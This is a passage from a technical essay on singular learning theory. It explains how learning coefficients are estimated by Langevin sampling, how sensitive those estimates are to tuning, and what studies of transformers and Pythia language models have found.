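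F ≈ nL + q log n

In a regular model, where the data determine every parameter, q is half the number of parameters. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that q cannot exceed this value in a singular model and is often lower, and attributes the reduction mostly to directions along which the model does not change.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives figures for a small network that represents six features in two dimensions. One solution arranges five features as a pentagon, with a loss of 0.06874 and a coefficient of 7. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.04819 and a coefficient of 8.5. With 100 examples, the pentagon is favoured because its free energy is lower, at about 39.1 compared with 44.0 for the hexagon. With 1,000 examples, the hexagon is favoured, at 106.9 compared with 117.1. According to the formula, the preference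 switches at about 445 examples, although the constants it omits could move that point considerably.

The hexagon fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, and its coefficient is higher by 3/2. Here each coefficient equals half the number of non-zero Hessian eigenvalues, so the example illustrates the trade-off but not the need to go beyond the Hessian.

Networks trained by gradient descent don't necessarily follow the Bayesian prediction. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian learning as the best-understood method for singular models. The forum reply concedes that machine-learning practice isn't Bayesian but argues that the Bayesian quantities are still relevant to it.

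### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Exact coefficients are known for only a few kinds of model, including linear networks. For others, Lau and colleagues sample weights w near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²), where β = 1/log n

The second term keeps the samples close to w*, and γ sets how strongly. The samples come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps on small batches, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards w*. The estimate is nβ times the average increase in loss from w* to the samples.

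The method works because the samples stray less far in steeper directions. If the loss is ½μw² and the pull is negligible, the samples have variance 1/(nβμ), so the loss rises by 1/(2nβ) on average. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 for any μ. The same calculation gives 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶.

But the pull is not always negligible. For a quadratic loss, the estimate is exactly half the effective dimension, with z = γ/(nβ). With 50,000 examples and γ = 1, the estimate would be about 411,000 for the anisotropic spectrum and 451,000 for the uniform one. With γ = 100, it would be about 22,000 and 42,000. The true coefficient is 500,000 for both. So the estimate, unlike the theoretical coefficient, is sensitive to small eigenvalues, but it also depends on the arbitrary constant γ.

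Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched the known coefficients in linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and raised test accuracy. Weight regularisation also lowered the estimate, whereas Granziol found that weight decay could raise the top eigenvalue. These results are encouraging, but most of these settings also produced correlations for ordinary sharpness, so they do not show that the coefficient would succeed across training recipes where sharpness failed. Lau and colleagues have no true values for ResNets and interpret only differences between similar models.

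Later work shows how much learning coefficient estimates depend on tuning. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only the sampler's settings on one trained model, and the estimate changed in proportion to the logarithm of γ. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), a calibrated estimate for one small network was 116.7 ± 2.2, while a fixed configuration gave 157 ± 57. The estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, and no calibration fixed it. A learning coefficient cannot be negative, so the sampler must have found weights with a lower average loss than the trained ones.

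*From Global to Local* (2025) warns that the standard sampler can return plausible but inaccurate values when its steps are too large. A version that adapts the step size to each weight was more stable, and its failures were easy to notice because it returned invalid numbers. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) adds that no theorem guarantees that the sampler converges, and that convergence is hard to check without known coefficients for comparison.

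### Learning coefficients in language models

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the local learning coefficient to follow stages of training in small transformers. It estimates the coefficient at checkpoints throughout training, although the coefficient is defined only at minima. The estimates can still be a useful record of how sensitive the loss is to sampled changes in the weights.

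Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, sought an independent check on coefficient estimates for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, whose true coefficients are unknown. They compressed the models, for example by storing each weight in fewer bits, and measured how much compression each could take before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimated coefficients were generally harder to compress. When the compression method was storing weights in fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training.

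This correlation supports the estimate as a measure of complexity, and a theorem in the same paper links the coefficient to the length of the shortest descriptions of the data. However, ordinary curvature could produce the same correlation, because rounding the weights and sampling near them both test how far the weights can be disturbed before the loss rises much. The experiments therefore do not show that degeneracy matters more than curvature, which is what the paper claims.

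Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, separated the two contributions in Pythia-1B. They perturbed one attention head or feed-forward block at a time, on strings of nested brackets, and kept only perturbations that barely changed the model's predictions. They measured how far the predictions moved from the trained model's own, which makes the trained weights an exact minimum. Within this region, the leading correction beyond the quadratic approximation was typically only 0.03% of the estimate at a setting equivalent to z = 0.0001, so in practice the estimate was half the effective dimension.

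The estimate also did not converge to a fixed value. Between z = 0.0001 and z = 0.000001, each tenfold reduction raised it about fourfold, because the spectrum has no gap at which the count could level off. Careful local sampling in this model therefore recovered almost nothing beyond second-derivative information, even though singular learning theory concerns what that information leaves out.

Standard sampling does detect something more, but it does so by moving far from the trained weights. Ji and colleagues found that it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this, the pull itself determined the estimate. Estimates from the standard sampler may be informative about the wider landscape, but they probably do not measure how volume scales close to the trained weights.

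Ji and colleagues then compared the geometry of each component with the effect of removing it. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in this effect, compared with 0.40 for the effective-dimension count at z = 0.000001. Much of the trace's correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, while the count was more specific to each component. But for the 26 components that carry out the bracket task, the count's correlation was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues suggest that these components grow stronger along directions that are already constrained, which raises the trace without adding to the count. At the final checkpoint, sampled estimates of the learning coefficient ranked the components much as removing them did on the artificial strings, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural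 text.
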